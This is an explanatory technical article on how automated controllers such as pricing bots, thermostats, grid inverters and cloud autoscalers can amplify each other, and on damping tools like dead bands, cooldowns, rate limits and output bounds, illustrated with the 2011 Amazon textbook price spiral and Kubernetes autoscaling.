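# Damping Tools That Keep Automated Controllers from Amplifying Each Other

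## How automated controllers amplify each other, and the tools against it

A controller is a program or device that measures something and acts to change it, without a person deciding each action. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off to keep the room near the temperature the occupant chose. Other controllers set prices in online shops, choose routes for Internet traffic, keep the frequency of power grids steady and trade shares. Many controllers have a counterpart, meaning another party's controller whose actions change what the first one measures. Each then reacts to the other, and a small disturbance can grow into an oscillation or a spiral. Damping tools are simple rules that engineers add to a controller to prevent this by limiting when, how fast or how far it may act. Each tool makes the controller somewhat worse at its ordinary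 job.

### Feedback, delay and loop gain

A controller's action changes the quantity it measures, and the new measurement affects its next action. Engineers call this loop feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, which counteracts a disturbance. When heat raises the temperature reading enough, the thermostat switches the heating off. Positive feedback amplifies a disturbance. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint noise, the amplifier makes the noise louder, and the microphone picks it up again, until the noise becomes a howl.

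Loop gain is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance. With a loop gain of 0.5, a disturbance of 8 units shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1, while with a loop gain of 1.5 it grows to 12, then 18, then 27. When two parties' controllers react to each other, the loop gain is the product of their separate effects. Neither party can calculate that product from its own program alone, so a rule that its owner tested alone and found harmless can still be part of a dangerous loop.

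Delay is the time between a change in the world and the effect of the controller's response. Sensors lag, messages take time to travel, and a radiator stays hot after the boiler stops. A good thermostat allows for this by switching the heating off slightly before the room reaches its target temperature.

### Runaway, stale measurements and synchronised surges

A loop gain above one causes runaway, in which a disturbance grows on each trip around the loop until something outside the loop stops it, such as a physical limit, an empty account or a person who intervenes. Accurate sensors don't prevent this, because the controllers are following their rules exactly.

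Stale measurements cause overshoot and oscillation. Suppose a quantity is 10 units above its target, and at each step a controller subtracts the whole error it has measured. If each reading is current, the error goes from 10 to 0 and stays there. If each reading is one step old, the controller removes the 10 units, but its next reading still shows the old error, so it subtracts 10 more and the error becomes −10. The error repeats the cycle 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 indefinitely.

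In the same example, let x be the error and k the share of the measured error that the controller removes at each step. With a fresh reading, x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t), and the error settles for any k between 0 and 2. With a reading one step old, x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1), and the error settles only for k between 0 and 1. One step of delay therefore halves the upper limit on k. Above that limit, the oscillations grow into a runaway. When several controllers correct the same error, their corrections add up, so each needs an even smaller k.

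Synchronised surges arise when many controllers act at the same moment, even if each one's behaviour is reasonable by itself. Suppose 1,000 programs lose their connection to a server together and each retries exactly ten seconds later. The server might well handle the retries if they were spread over those ten seconds, at an average of 100 per second. Instead, it receives all 1,000 at once, and if the surge crashes it, the same 1,000 programs retry ten seconds after that.

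Real failures often mix these mechanisms, but the remedies differ. Random delays help when a thousand clients retry a server at once, but they don't stop two sellers' programs from repeatedly raising each other's prices, which a price ceiling would limit.

### The $23 million textbook

Two booksellers on Amazon produced an unusually clear case of runaway in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen described it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A researcher in his laboratory went to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology by Peter Lawrence. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, looked like serious businesses, one with over 8,000 customer ratings from the past year and the other with over 125,000.

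Eisen reloaded the page the next day and found that both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million, less than $5,000 apart. By evening bordeebook's had reached $3,536,675.57. He kept watching and worked out the pattern. Once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

If bordeebook's price is b, profnath's becomes 0.9983·b, and bordeebook's next price is 1.270589 × 0.9983 × b, or about 1.2684·b. The loop gain is thus about 1.2684, so the price grew by 26.8% per daily round and doubled roughly every three days. Eight more rounds from $3,536,675.57 give a price within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 at which bordeebook's copy peaked on 18 April, so Eisen's figures are consistent. A book that started at $100 would need about 52 rounds, or seven and a half weeks, to reach that peak.

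Each rule makes some commercial sense alone. Eisen supposed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. His preferred explanation for bordeebook was that it did not own the book, relied on its better reputation to attract a buyer, and would use its mark-up to cover the cost of then buying a copy elsewhere. These motives are guesses, but the evidence for the multipliers is strong, since they fit the published prices to several digits. The mark-up did not need to be large, because against a rival who undercuts by 0.17%, any mark-up above about 0.17% pushes the loop gain over one.

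The used copies at $35.54 did not hold the price down either. Judging by the pattern, each program's only input was the other's price, with no term for cost, sales or the rest of the market. If bordeebook had set its price at the average of a fixed $100 and its usual marked-up version of profnath's price, the loop gain would have been 0.63, and bordeebook's price would have settled on its own at about $137.

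On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Accounts differ on who intervened. Eisen wrote only that somebody noticed. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, credited profnath, while UPI (2011) reported Eisen's view that an Amazon worker had probably corrected the prices by hand. Anderson also found the price back up at $237.19 on 23 April. That single figure doesn't match what the two multipliers would produce from the reset prices, so one of the rules may have changed in the meantime. A renewed rise is still what one would expect if the correction lowered the price without removing the cause.

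A crude price ceiling would have contained the spiral within days. If a book is worth $100 and bordeebook's program has a maximum price of $200, bordeebook's price rises to $126.84 in the first round and $160.89 in the second. In the third round, its rule yields $204.08, so the ceiling holds the price at $200. Profnath's price then settles at $199.66, and both prices stop changing. If only profnath had such a ceiling, its price would stop at $200 and bordeebook's at $254.12. Either party can therefore contain this loop without the other's cooperation or even knowledge. However, the ceiling does not find the right price, so the $100 book stays on sale at about twice its worth.

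Automated pricing can also drive prices down. Hern (2012), in *Robo-pricing gone wrong*, quoted a *Financial Times* report that Amazon sellers use third-party software to keep their prices, for example, $1 below their rivals'. Two sellers with that rule would lower the price by $2 each round, so a $100 book would be free after 50 rounds unless one of them had set a floor. Eisen thought it impossible that he had stumbled on the only pricing loop, and Chen, Mislove and Wilson, in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, noted that the tools had spread from large retailers to small sellers, but it is hard to say how often pricing loops occur.

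### The damping tools

A dead band is a range of error within which the controller does not act. A heating controller with a dead band of half a degree does not respond to a brief draught that cools the room by less than that. Two controllers with dead bands do not pass disturbances smaller than the bands back and forth, but larger ones still get through.

Hysteresis means using separate thresholds for switching on and switching off, so a small reversal doesn't trigger a switch. A heating system, for example, might turn on below 19 degrees and off above 21. With a single threshold at 20, it could switch rapidly on and off, which engineers call flapping.

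A cooldown is a minimum wait between actions. It gives each action's effect time to show up in the measurements, so the controller is less likely to act on stale readings. It limits how fast a runaway grows but doesn't stop it. Profnath's program changed its price once a day, as if under a 24-hour cooldown, and the price still grew by more than a quarter each day.

With backoff, a program waits longer after each failure before retrying, for instance 1 second, then 2, 4 and 8. This reduces the load on a struggling server, and it lowers the loop gain when load causes failures and failures cause retries. However, programs that fail at the same time and follow the same schedule will still retry at the same time.

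Jitter is a random component added to a delay. It spreads requests that would otherwise arrive together over a longer period, which lowers the peak without changing the total.

A rate limit caps how fast an output may change, or how many actions a controller may take in a given time. Suppose bordeebook's price could rise by at most 5% a day. The $100 book's price would still compound, but it would pass $200 on the fifteenth day instead of the third, and $1 million after about 189 days.

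A step limit caps the size of a single action. With a limit of $10 per change, the book's price would reach $200 after ten rounds, but it would take 99,990 rounds, or more than 270 years of daily changes, to reach $1 million. A fixed dollar limit makes compound growth linear, which a percentage cap cannot do. Both kinds of limit mainly give somebody more time to notice the problem.

An output bound is a fixed lower or upper limit on what the controller may command, like the $200 maximum above. It stops a runaway at a known level whatever the loop gain, provided someone chose a sensible level in advance.

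A kill threshold is a measured level at which a separate check switches the controller off or blocks its actions. Trading halts on stock exchanges work this way. A kill threshold works even when nobody knows what went wrong, but it stops useful actions along with harmful ones, and somebody has to decide when to start again.

| Tool | Acts on | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead band | Error | Oscillation and runaway, for small disturbances only | Errors inside the band remain |
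| Hysteresis | Error | Oscillation, especially flapping | Wider swings; later switching |
| Cooldown | Time | Oscillation from stale measurements | No response to a second change during the wait |
| Backoff | Time | Runaway through retries and overload | Slow recovery once the fault has gone |
| Jitter | Time | Synchronised surges | Extra waiting; less predictable timing |
| Rate limit | Speed | Runaway (slows it); surges, if it caps the number of actions | Lag behind large genuine changes |
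| Step limit | Size | Runaway (slows it); overshoot | Large corrections take many steps |
| Output bound | Size | Runaway (stops it at the bound) | No access to genuine values beyond the bound |
| Kill threshold | Permission | Any failure that reaches the threshold, chiefly runaway | Loss of the controller's useful work; a decision on restarting |

### Yardsticks for the cost of damping

Damping tools slow a controller's response to genuine changes. A day's delay may lose a bookseller a sale, but in other settings the delay is itself dangerous. Reducing a controller's activity calms a system only if the system does not depend on the controller for its stability. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was unstable, and the pilot had to correct it constantly to stay in the air, so a compulsory pause between corrections would have brought it down.

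Uncorrected error is the gap that remains between the measured quantity and its target after the controller has finished acting. Examples are the half-degree that a dead band allows and the extra $100 on the price of the capped textbook. An operator can usually measure this gap and often accepts it knowingly.

False suppression occurs when a damping tool blocks a change that should have gone through. If collectors would pay $300 for a scarce book, a $200 ceiling suppresses a correct price. False suppression is harder to measure than lag or leftover error because someone first has to establish which blocked changes were correct, and blocking them removes much of the evidence.

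Loss of effect after adaptation is the part of a tool's benefit that disappears once counterparts change their behaviour in response to it, whether by learning or by redesign. For example, a rival who knows that a seller's program changes its price only once a day can undercut it a minute after each change and stay cheapest until the next. There is a hint of this in the textbook case, where Eisen and the people he talked to soon began to think about how to exploit prices that they could predict to the fifth significant digit. Measuring the loss requires comparing the tool's performance before and after counterparts have had time to respond, so a test against fixed counterparts is not enough.

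### What each kind of evidence can show

Control theory gives exact results for a stated model. The limit on k derived above is certain for that equation and that delay, but a particular server or seller may not behave like the equation. In a simulation, an engineer can compare fairly by running the same disturbance with and without a tool and changing nothing else. The weakness of simulation is that the other controllers do only what the programmer wrote.

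Measurements on the Internet, in power grids and in markets involve real equipment and real opponents, but they make it hard to isolate a tool's effect. Operators seldom leave a similar group of controllers undamped for comparison, and other conditions change in the same months that the tool is introduced. Incident reports can establish that a failure happened, and often how, but they can't show how often a tool works, because people rarely report disturbances that die out early. Eisen's account has the same limit, since he found the textbook because its price was already absurd.

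Game theory and experiments with counterparts that learn address adaptation directly, but mostly with few players and simple rules. Applying their results to trading firms or grid operators, who have more at stake and more ways to respond, takes judgment.

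## Control theory of dead bands, hysteresis and limits on size and speed

### Several controllers correcting one error

Suppose N controllers read the same error e at the same moment, and each removes a fraction k of it. Together they remove Nke, so the next error is (1 − Nk)e. The error shrinks only if Nk is between 0 and 2. With N = 1, this is the range for k that applied to a single controller with fresh readings.

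Three controllers with k = 0.8 are outside that range, although one alone would cut an error of 10 to 2 and then to 0.4. Together they subtract 24 from an error of 10, so the error becomes −14, then 19.6 and then −27.4. They overshoot because all three act on the same reading at once, and they would converge quickly if they took turns.

Lowering k helps, but only up to a certain number of controllers. With k = 0.3, three controllers cut an error of 10 to 1 and then to 0.1, but seven turn it into −11 and then 12.1. The setting is safe for at most six controllers. If the readings are one step old, the upper limit on Nk falls from 2 to 1, and the setting is safe for only three. A designer who doesn't know how many other controllers there are can choose a very low k, but correction is then slow. Without delay, k = 0.1 is safe for up to 19 controllers, but a controller acting alone needs 22 steps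 to reduce an error to a tenth.

If the controllers use different fractions, the sum of the fractions has to stay below 2. A party whose two counterparts each use 0.8 must keep its own k below 0.4. With three such counterparts, the sum is 2.4 before the party adds its own k, so no positive k can bring it below 2. This is harder to fix than the price spiral between the two Amazon booksellers, which either seller could have contained alone with a ceiling.

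Solar inverters on a shared power line are a real example of the model. Each inverter can raise or lower the voltage by adjusting its reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Under the common "droop" rule, the adjustment is proportional to the local voltage error, and the slope of the rule corresponds to k. Zhu and Liu (2015), in *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power*, report that the slope must be small for stability, which leaves much of the inverters' capacity unused. In their alternative, each inverter calculates a new output from its own voltage and its last output, limits the result to its allowed range, and moves part or all of the way there. They prove that this converges without any communication between inverters, so limiting output need not prevent convergence.

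However, the proof requires suitable step sizes, which depend on the network's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. A utility has that information, but the owner of one inverter probably does not. *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017) adds that inverters on long rural lines need more cautious slopes, and that using one fixed slope for all inverters makes instability more likely.

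### A step limit and a dead band in the same model

With k = 0.8 and a step limit of 2, three controllers can together remove at most 6 units at a time. An error of 10 falls to 4 and then to −2. Each controller then corrects by only 1.6, which is below the limit, and the error rises to 2.8. After that it alternates between −3.2 and 2.8. The step limit keeps the error from growing without bound but leaves a permanent oscillation with a swing of 6 units, the size of the largest joint step.

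A dead band of ±3.5 alone does not stop an error that starts at 10 from growing. Outside the band, each error is 1.4 times as large as the one before, so the error never enters the band. The band only prevents growth from disturbances of 3.5 or less, which it leaves uncorrected.

With both tools, the error goes from 10 to 4 to −2 and stays there. The dead band is 7 units wide and the joint step is at most 6, so the error cannot jump across the band. In general, the two tools together bring the error to rest from any starting point if the width of the band is at least N times the step limit.

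| Setting | Three controllers | Seven controllers |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.8, no damping tool | 10, −14, 19.6, −27.4: runaway | 10, −46, 211.6: runaway |
| k = 0.8, step limit 2 | 10, 4, −2, 2.8, −3.2, 2.8: permanent cycle | 10, −4, 10, −4: permanent cycle |
| k = 0.8, dead band ±3.5 | 10, −14, 19.6, −27.4: runaway | 10, −46, 211.6: runaway |
| k = 0.8, both tools | 10, 4, −2, −2: rest | 10, −4, 10, −4: permanent cycle |
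| k = 0.3, no damping tool | 10, 1, 0.1: converges | 10, −11, 12.1: runaway |

The combination leaves 2 units of error uncorrected, and it is slow. It takes 17 steps to bring a disturbance of 100 within the band, whereas three undamped controllers with k = 0.3 take two. The combination also depends on N as much as the choice of k does. Seven controllers have a joint step of 14, twice the width of the band, and they oscillate between 10 and −4, though this is still better than the runaway error that seven controllers with k = 0.3 produce.

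If only one of three owners adds the two tools, an initial error of 10 settles into a cycle between about 5 and −5, because the two undamped controllers together remove 1.6 times the error and the damped one removes another 2 units. If two owners add the tools, the error goes to zero. This is better than when all three add them, because the remaining undamped controller corrects the error the others leave.

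### Hysteresis and switching frequency

With hysteresis thresholds at 19 and 21 degrees, the heating may be on or off at 20, depending on which threshold the room temperature crossed last. The output of a dead band depends only on its current input. The trade uses these terms loosely, and ICS Schneider warns in a guide to temperature switches that "deadband" can mean either the gap between a switch's two thresholds or a neutral zone between heating and cooling.

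The narrower the hysteresis band, the more often the controller switches. If the band is *W* degrees wide and the room warms at *a* degrees per hour and cools at *b* degrees per hour, a full cycle takes *W/a + W/b* hours. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, a cycle takes 90 minutes with a 2-degree band and 9 minutes with a 0.2-degree band. Schneider Electric's *Switching On/Off (2-Point Control)* (2024) says that in building controls, a narrow band keeps the temperature steadier but makes the equipment switch more often and wear out sooner.

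Delay limits how much a narrow band can reduce the temperature swing. If the room takes five minutes to respond to a switch, the temperature overshoots by a third of a degree at the top of the band and a sixth at the bottom. The swing is then half a degree wider than the band, so no choice of thresholds can bring it below half a degree. A 0.2-degree band, for example, produces a swing of 0.7 degrees and a cycle of about 32 minutes.

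Two hysteresis bands that work well separately can still conflict. Suppose a tenant's heater switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and a landlord's more powerful air conditioner switches on at 20.5 and off at 18.5. The heater warms the room to 20.5, then the air conditioner starts and cools it to 18.5. The room never reaches 21, so the heater runs all day. A neutral zone between the bands prevents this. If the air conditioner switches on at 23 and off at 21.5, it stops before the room is cold enough to start the heater.

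### How a dead band can cause a cycle

Many controllers use integral action, which means they add a running total of past errors to their response. A proportional response depends only on the present error, and a PI controller combines the two. Åström and Murray (2020) show in *Feedback Systems* that integral action is popular because the total keeps changing as long as any error remains, so if the system comes to rest, the error must be zero. A dead band interferes with this because the total stops changing while some error remains.

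In one example, a tank's inflow exceeds its outflow by enough to raise the level 0.3 cm a minute. Once a minute, a PI controller sets the outflow to a stored value plus the level error, then raises the stored value by half the error. Starting from zero, the error runs 0.3, 0.3, 0.15, 0, −0.075 and dies out. With a dead band of ±1 cm, the level rises to 1.2 before the controller acts. The correction brings the level down to 0.3 and raises the stored value by 0.6. Inside the band the controller holds the outflow at the stored value, which is now 0.3 too high, so the level drifts down to −1.2 and the same thing happens in reverse. The level swings between 1.2 and −1.2 indefinitely, so the largest error is four times what it was without the dead band.

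The cycle persists because the controller holds its output constant inside the band, and that constant almost never balances the inflow exactly. The one-minute interval also contributes, because a controller with no delay could bring the level to rest at the edge of the band. *Switched control for quantized feedback systems* (2017) gives a similar example with rounded numbers. A PI controller rounds any error smaller than a half to zero, and its output is also rounded, so it cannot match a constant disturbance of 1.2. The rounded error eventually alternates between −1 and 1.

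McMillan's *How to Eliminate Split Range Oscillations in Process Control* gives a practitioner's rule that a dead band causes a cycle if integration occurs at two or more points in the loop. The tank has two, since the level accumulates flow and the controller accumulates error. A heated room that loses warmth through its walls does not integrate, so its temperature settles when the heating is held constant. If it settles inside the band, neither the temperature nor the heating changes further. McMillan is writing about a controller that operates two valves, such as one for steam and one for cooling water. Engineers sometimes put a dead band at the changeover to stop needless switching between the valves, and he advises against it.

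Dead bands also arise by accident, as when a valve with too much friction ignores small changes in its signal. *Stick-slip and convergence of feedback-controlled systems with Coulomb friction* (2020) explains that, under integral action, the stored total grows steadily while the mechanism sticks, until the force overcomes the friction and the mechanism jumps. It usually jumps too far, leaving an error in the other direction, and the process repeats. By McMillan's rule, one point of integration is enough for this kind of friction to cause a cycle. Instrumentation Tools compares a sticky valve to a delay of variable length, and notes that a less aggressive controller only makes the cycle slower. *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (2020) cites an estimate that control valves account for 30% of oscillation problems in industrial process loops.

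Engineers still combine dead bands with integral action. *OperAItor* (2026) simulates a chemical plant supervised by AI agents, in which eight PI controllers with dead bands do the basic regulation. When the cooling water warmed by 3 degrees, the pressure in the distillation column deviated by at most 0.011 bar. The test had no comparison without dead bands, so it shows only that the combination can work.

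### Describing functions

The cycles above came from calculating one step after another. For continuous systems, engineers often use a describing function, an approximation that predicts whether a loop containing a limit or a switch will oscillate, and how strongly. They feed a sine wave into the element and examine the output, which might be a sine wave with its peaks cut off. Because the output repeats, it is a sum of sine waves, one at the input frequency and the rest at multiples of it. The describing function keeps only the wave at the input frequency and records its size relative to the input and its lag behind it. Unlike an ordinary amplifier's response, a limiter's response changes with the strength of the input.

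A steady oscillation is possible at any amplitude where one trip around the loop returns the wave with the same size and phase. *On the Analysis of Stability, Sensitivity and Transparency in Variable Admittance Control* (2025) applies this condition to a robot whose motors have a maximum speed. The describing function of a cap on size has no lag and only falls as the input grows, because the cap cuts off more of a large wave than of a small one.

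The same reasoning explains the cycle under the step limit of 2. At an error of 3, each of the three controllers removes 2 units, or two-thirds of the error. Together they remove 6 units, twice the error, so its sign reverses and its size stays the same. At an error of 10, they remove a smaller share, so the error shrinks. Below 2.5, the limit has no effect and the error grows by the usual factor of 1.4. Large and small errors both end up in a cycle of about ±3.

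Åström and Murray describe commercial controllers that tune themselves at the push of a button by temporarily replacing their normal rule with an on-off switch. The loop starts to oscillate, and the controller calculates suitable settings from the size and period of the oscillation. If the switch output alternates between d and −d and the measured quantity swings by a either way, a proportional controller would begin to oscillate at a gain of 4d/(πa). The factor 4/π comes from the describing function, since a square wave of height d contains a sine wave of height 4d/π.

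*Steady-State Oscillations in Nonlinear Systems* lists three conditions for the method. The element must not change over time, it must not produce waves slower than its input, and the rest of the loop must filter out nearly all the extra waves at higher frequencies. Most machinery meets the last condition because its heavy or slow parts don't follow fast vibrations, but a program that can change a price instantly has no slow part to filter them out.

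### The lag of a rate limiter

A rate limit caps how fast an output can follow a moving demand. If the demand is a sine wave of amplitude A and frequency ω (in radians per second), its maximum rate of change is Aω. The output follows the demand exactly if the rate limit R is at least Aω. If R is much lower, the output always moves at its maximum rate, rising while it is below the demand and falling while it is above, so it traces a triangle wave.

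Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, derive the lag from this picture in a few steps:

1. The output rises for half a period, which lasts π/ω, and covers a distance of πR/ω. It therefore peaks at half that distance from the centre, πR/(2ω).
2. The output turns round at the moment when it meets the demand, which is already on its way down.
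3. If the demand passed its own peak an angle φ earlier, its value at that moment is A cos φ.
4. Setting A cos φ equal to πR/(2ω) gives φ = arccos(πR/(2Aω)).

When the peak demanded rate is twice the limit, the lag φ is arccos(π/4), or about 38 degrees, roughly a tenth of a cycle. Marino and Sodja (2026), in *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems*, state that the formula holds only when the peak demanded rate is at least 1.86 times the limit. When the peak is between 1 and 1.86 times the limit, the output is rate-limited for only part of each cycle, and the lag is smaller.

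| Peak demanded rate ÷ rate limit | Lag | Size of the output's main wave relative to the demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0° | 100% |
| 2 | 38° | 64% |
| 4 | 67° | 32% |
| 10 | 81° | 13% |

Lag is dangerous because negative feedback has to push against the error. If a correction arrives half a cycle late, the error has changed sign and the correction makes it larger. Every loop already has some lag from its sensors and machinery. The phase margin is how much more lag the loop can have, at the frequency where its gain is one, before it oscillates. In a loop with a margin of 50 degrees, an extra 38 degrees of lag uses up most of the margin and an extra 67 exceeds it. The rate limiter also makes the correction smaller, which lowers the loop gain and partly offsets the effect of the lag, but Klyde and Mitchell consider the lag the dominant effect.

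The model's step limit avoids this problem because each action depends only on the present error. A rate-limited output, in contrast, is still catching up with the demand when the demand reverses.

Yuan, Chen and Fei, in *Analysis of Actuator Rate Limit Effects on First-Order Plus Time-Delay Systems*, simulated a loop with a short delay and a phase margin of 50 degrees, and tightened the actuator's rate limit in stages from 300 to 4. A conventional controller oscillated widely but remained stable at 22, and became unstable at tighter limits. A less common controller, designed to the same phase margin, was still stable at 5. Controllers with the same phase margin can therefore differ in how tight a rate limit they tolerate.

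Engineers often add rate limits to protect machinery from wear or excessive loads, and in many cases these limits do no harm. Klyde and Mitchell describe a 1997 flight-test project by students of the US Air Force Test Pilot School in which one configuration was an aircraft that was stable without feedback. The pilot rated it 2 with a limit of 20 degrees per second on its elevator and 4 without the limit, on a scale where lower is better. His commands seldom reached the limit, and when they did, it softened an abrupt response. This is one pilot's rating of one task, but it fits the theory that a limiter adds lag only while it is active.

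The lag is dangerous because it appears suddenly. A loop can pass every test with small disturbances and then lose most of its phase margin in the first large one, a pattern that has contributed to aircraft accidents. Marino and Sodja also derive conditions under which one demand can produce several steady responses, so a small change in the demand's frequency can make the loop jump between them.

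### Windup and anti-windup

Limits cause a different problem, called windup, in controllers with integral action. While a limit holds the output back, the error persists and the controller's running total of it keeps growing, to no effect. When the error changes sign, the controller first has to work off the excess.

Åström and Murray illustrate integrator windup with a simulated cruise control. Five seconds into the run, the car reaches a hill so steep that it slows down and the controller soon demands more than full throttle. At full throttle the engine's torque is only slightly more than the slope requires, so the car regains speed slowly while the controller's accumulated speed error grows. At 25 seconds the car is back at its set speed, but the controller still demands more than full throttle, so the car keeps accelerating. It overshoots by a wide margin and settles only at about 40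 seconds.

Anti-windup is any method that stops the total from growing while a limit is active. In Åström and Murray's version, the controller subtracts the actual output from the commanded output and uses the difference to pull the stored total back. The commanded output then stays close to the limit, and the throttle closes as soon as the error changes sign. This removes the large overshoot in the same simulation. The controllers in *OperAItor* more simply stop adding to the total whenever the output is at its limit and adding more would push it beyond.

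Anti-windup prevents the overshoot but does not make the car climb any faster, because the slower response comes from the limit itself, according to University of Illinois' *Integrator Anti-windup*. The method also requires data on, or a model of, what the controller's limit let through. That is easy to get when the owner set the limit. If another party blocks or trims the action, that information has to reach the controller somehow, or its total will keep growing.

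### The assumption of fixed and known counterparts

All these results treat the rest of the loop as fixed and known. Applying the bound on Nk requires knowing the number of controllers and the share each one removes. Åström and Murray's stability test for anti-windup requires a mathematical model of the process, and for any one controller the process includes all the other controllers.

Small measurement errors can keep a system from settling. Weitenberg, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Decentralized Secondary Frequency Control in Power Systems*, studied generators that each use integral action to restore the frequency they share. They proved that in their model the system returns to the correct frequency from any starting point. They then added a slight constant bias to each generator's frequency reading. If the biases differ at all, the system has no steady state at a common frequency.

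A heater and an air conditioner with integral action can work against each other even when both have a target of 20 degrees. Suppose the heater's thermometer reads 0.1 degrees too low and the air conditioner's reads 0.1 too high. When the room is at exactly 20 degrees, the heater's reading is 19.9 and the air conditioner's is 20.1, so both keep increasing their output until one reaches full power. A dead band of 0.1 degrees on each controller would let both rest at 20. For power grids, Weitenberg and colleagues propose letting each controller's stored total slowly leak away, which restores a steady state but leaves a small frequency error. A slower leak reduces that error but makes the controller almost as fragile as one without a leak.

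The theory applies even less to counterparts that adjust themselves, because they violate the first condition for describing functions, that the element must not change over time. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) warns that an existing anti-windup design, which had no stability proof for adaptive controllers, may make some of them unstable.

Owners can cause the same effect by redesigning the controllers, even if the machines learn nothing. Suppose the owners of the three damped controllers are unhappy with the 2 units of leftover error and narrow their dead bands from ±3.5 to ±2.5. The band is now 5 units wide, less than the joint step of 6. A test with a disturbance of 10 would not reveal the mistake, because the error still goes to 4 and comes to rest at −2. With a disturbance of 9, the error goes to 3, then to −3, and alternates between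 them permanently.

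## Theory of cooldowns and random delays

Cooldowns and random delays change when a controller acts, not how strongly it acts. Suppose an online service is short of 10 servers, and a new server takes five minutes to start. A controller that checks once a minute and orders whatever is missing will order 10 servers at minute 0 and 10 more at minutes 1, 2, 3 and 4, because the shortage it measures hasn't changed. It will have ordered 50 before the first one arrives. With a five-minute cooldown, it orders 10 and finds no shortage at its next check.

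Huawei Cloud's *What Is a Cooldown Period?* describes this failure in a commercial service. A traffic peak sets off an alarm, and the system adds a server. The alarm keeps going off while that server starts, and each alarm adds another server. Once they are all running, the load is too low and the system removes servers. Huawei's default cooldown is 300 seconds. AWS's *Scaling cooldowns for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* gives the same default and tells customers to choose their own value based on how long their servers take to start.

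That advice matters because a cooldown shorter than the start-up time only partly works. The controller places the same order more than once, and the total number of orders is the start-up time divided by the cooldown, rounded up. With a five-minute start-up, a two-minute cooldown produces three orders, or 30 servers. With a seven-minute start-up, the 300-second default produces two orders.

### When demand is still rising

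If demand keeps rising, the cooldown prolongs the shortage. Suppose the shortage starts at 10 servers and demand rises by 2 servers a minute. With a five-minute cooldown, the controller orders 10 servers at minute 0. When they arrive at minute 5, demand has risen by another 10, so the system is still 10 servers short. The controller orders 10 more, but the shortage climbs to 18 before they arrive, and the cycle repeats for as long as demand grows. Without a cooldown, the shortage ends at minute 6, but by then the controller has ordered 80 servers, only 30 of which will be needed at minute 10.

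A controller can avoid both problems by keeping a record of its orders. Every minute, it subtracts the servers already on their way from the shortfall and orders the difference, which is 10 at first and then 2 a minute.

| Rule | Steady shortage of 10 | Shortage of 10, demand rising by 2 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Check every minute, no cooldown | Orders 50 | No shortage from minute 6; 50 surplus servers at minute 10 if it removes none |
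| Five-minute cooldown | Orders 10 | Shortage moves between 10 and 18 |
| Check every minute, subtract servers on order | Orders 10 | Shortage stays at 10 from minute 5 |

The last 10 servers are the growth in demand during one five-minute start-up, at 2 servers a minute. Only a forecast or spare capacity can remove them. The record of orders therefore works better than the cooldown in this example, but it covers only the controller's own orders. If three teams each measure the same shortage of 10 servers in a shared pool, they order 30 in total, and neither a cooldown nor a record of its own orders lets a team see what the other two have ordered.

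### Fast growth and slow shrinkage in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs on groups of machines, has a horizontal autoscaler that changes the number of pods (running copies of a program). According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the autoscaler checks every 15 seconds by default. It multiplies the current number of pods by the ratio of measured to target use and rounds up, so 10 pods at twice their target processor use become 20.

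Fifteen seconds later the 10 new pods may still be starting. The autoscaler counts pods that are not yet ready as using nothing, so the average over all 20 is exactly the target and it adds no more. If it averaged only the 10 working pods, it would again compute a ratio of 2 and raise the total from 20 to 40. If demand has meanwhile risen and the working pods are at 2.6 times their target, the average over all 20 is 1.3 times the target and the autoscaler raises the total to 26. It can therefore respond to real growth during start-up, which a cooldown would prevent.

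Start-up can also make demand look too high, because some programs use a lot of processor time while they warm up. An autoscaler that treated this as demand would add more pods, which would warm up in turn. Kubernetes ignores processor readings from a pod's first five minutes unless the pod was ready throughout the measurement. AWS's *Set the default instance warmup for an Auto Scaling group* describes a similar setting that keeps a new server's readings out of the group's average for a chosen time.

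When scaling down, Kubernetes uses a stabilisation window, 300 seconds long by default. The autoscaler applies the highest pod count it has calculated in the past five minutes. If the load needs 20 pods, then 12 for three minutes, then 20 again, the count stays at 20, leaving eight pods idle for those three minutes. The waste can be much greater, because a load that needs 20 pods for a moment every four minutes and 12 the rest of the time will keep 20 running permanently.

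Growth has no such window. By default, the autoscaler may double the number of pods or add four, whichever is more, every 15 seconds, so five checks can take a program from 1 pod to 80. *KEP-853*, the Kubernetes design document for these speed settings, includes the case of an owner who wants a program to grow as fast as possible and shrink very gradually. In its example, the number of pods rises tenfold each minute.

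The asymmetry exists because an owner can remove an unneeded pod at once but has to wait to replace one removed too early. Kubernetes' *KEP-4951* (2024) notes that pods usually take longer to start than to stop, and that meeting a rise in load is usually more urgent than freeing machines. This argument applies only to capacity. A bookseller's program that raised prices quickly and lowered them slowly would have made the Amazon spiral harder to undo.

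The autoscaler also has a dead band, which Kubernetes calls a tolerance. It does nothing while the ratio is within 10% of 1. With 100 pods and a ratio of 1.07, the formula gives 107 pods, but the autoscaler keeps 100. Users complained that on large deployments 10% amounts to hundreds of pods and that the tolerance slows the response to surges. Owners can now set separate tolerances for scaling each program up and down, a feature that Kubernetes (2026) declared stable in version 1.37. Kubernetes warns that with a tolerance below 10% the autoscaler may scale up and down as often as every 30 seconds.

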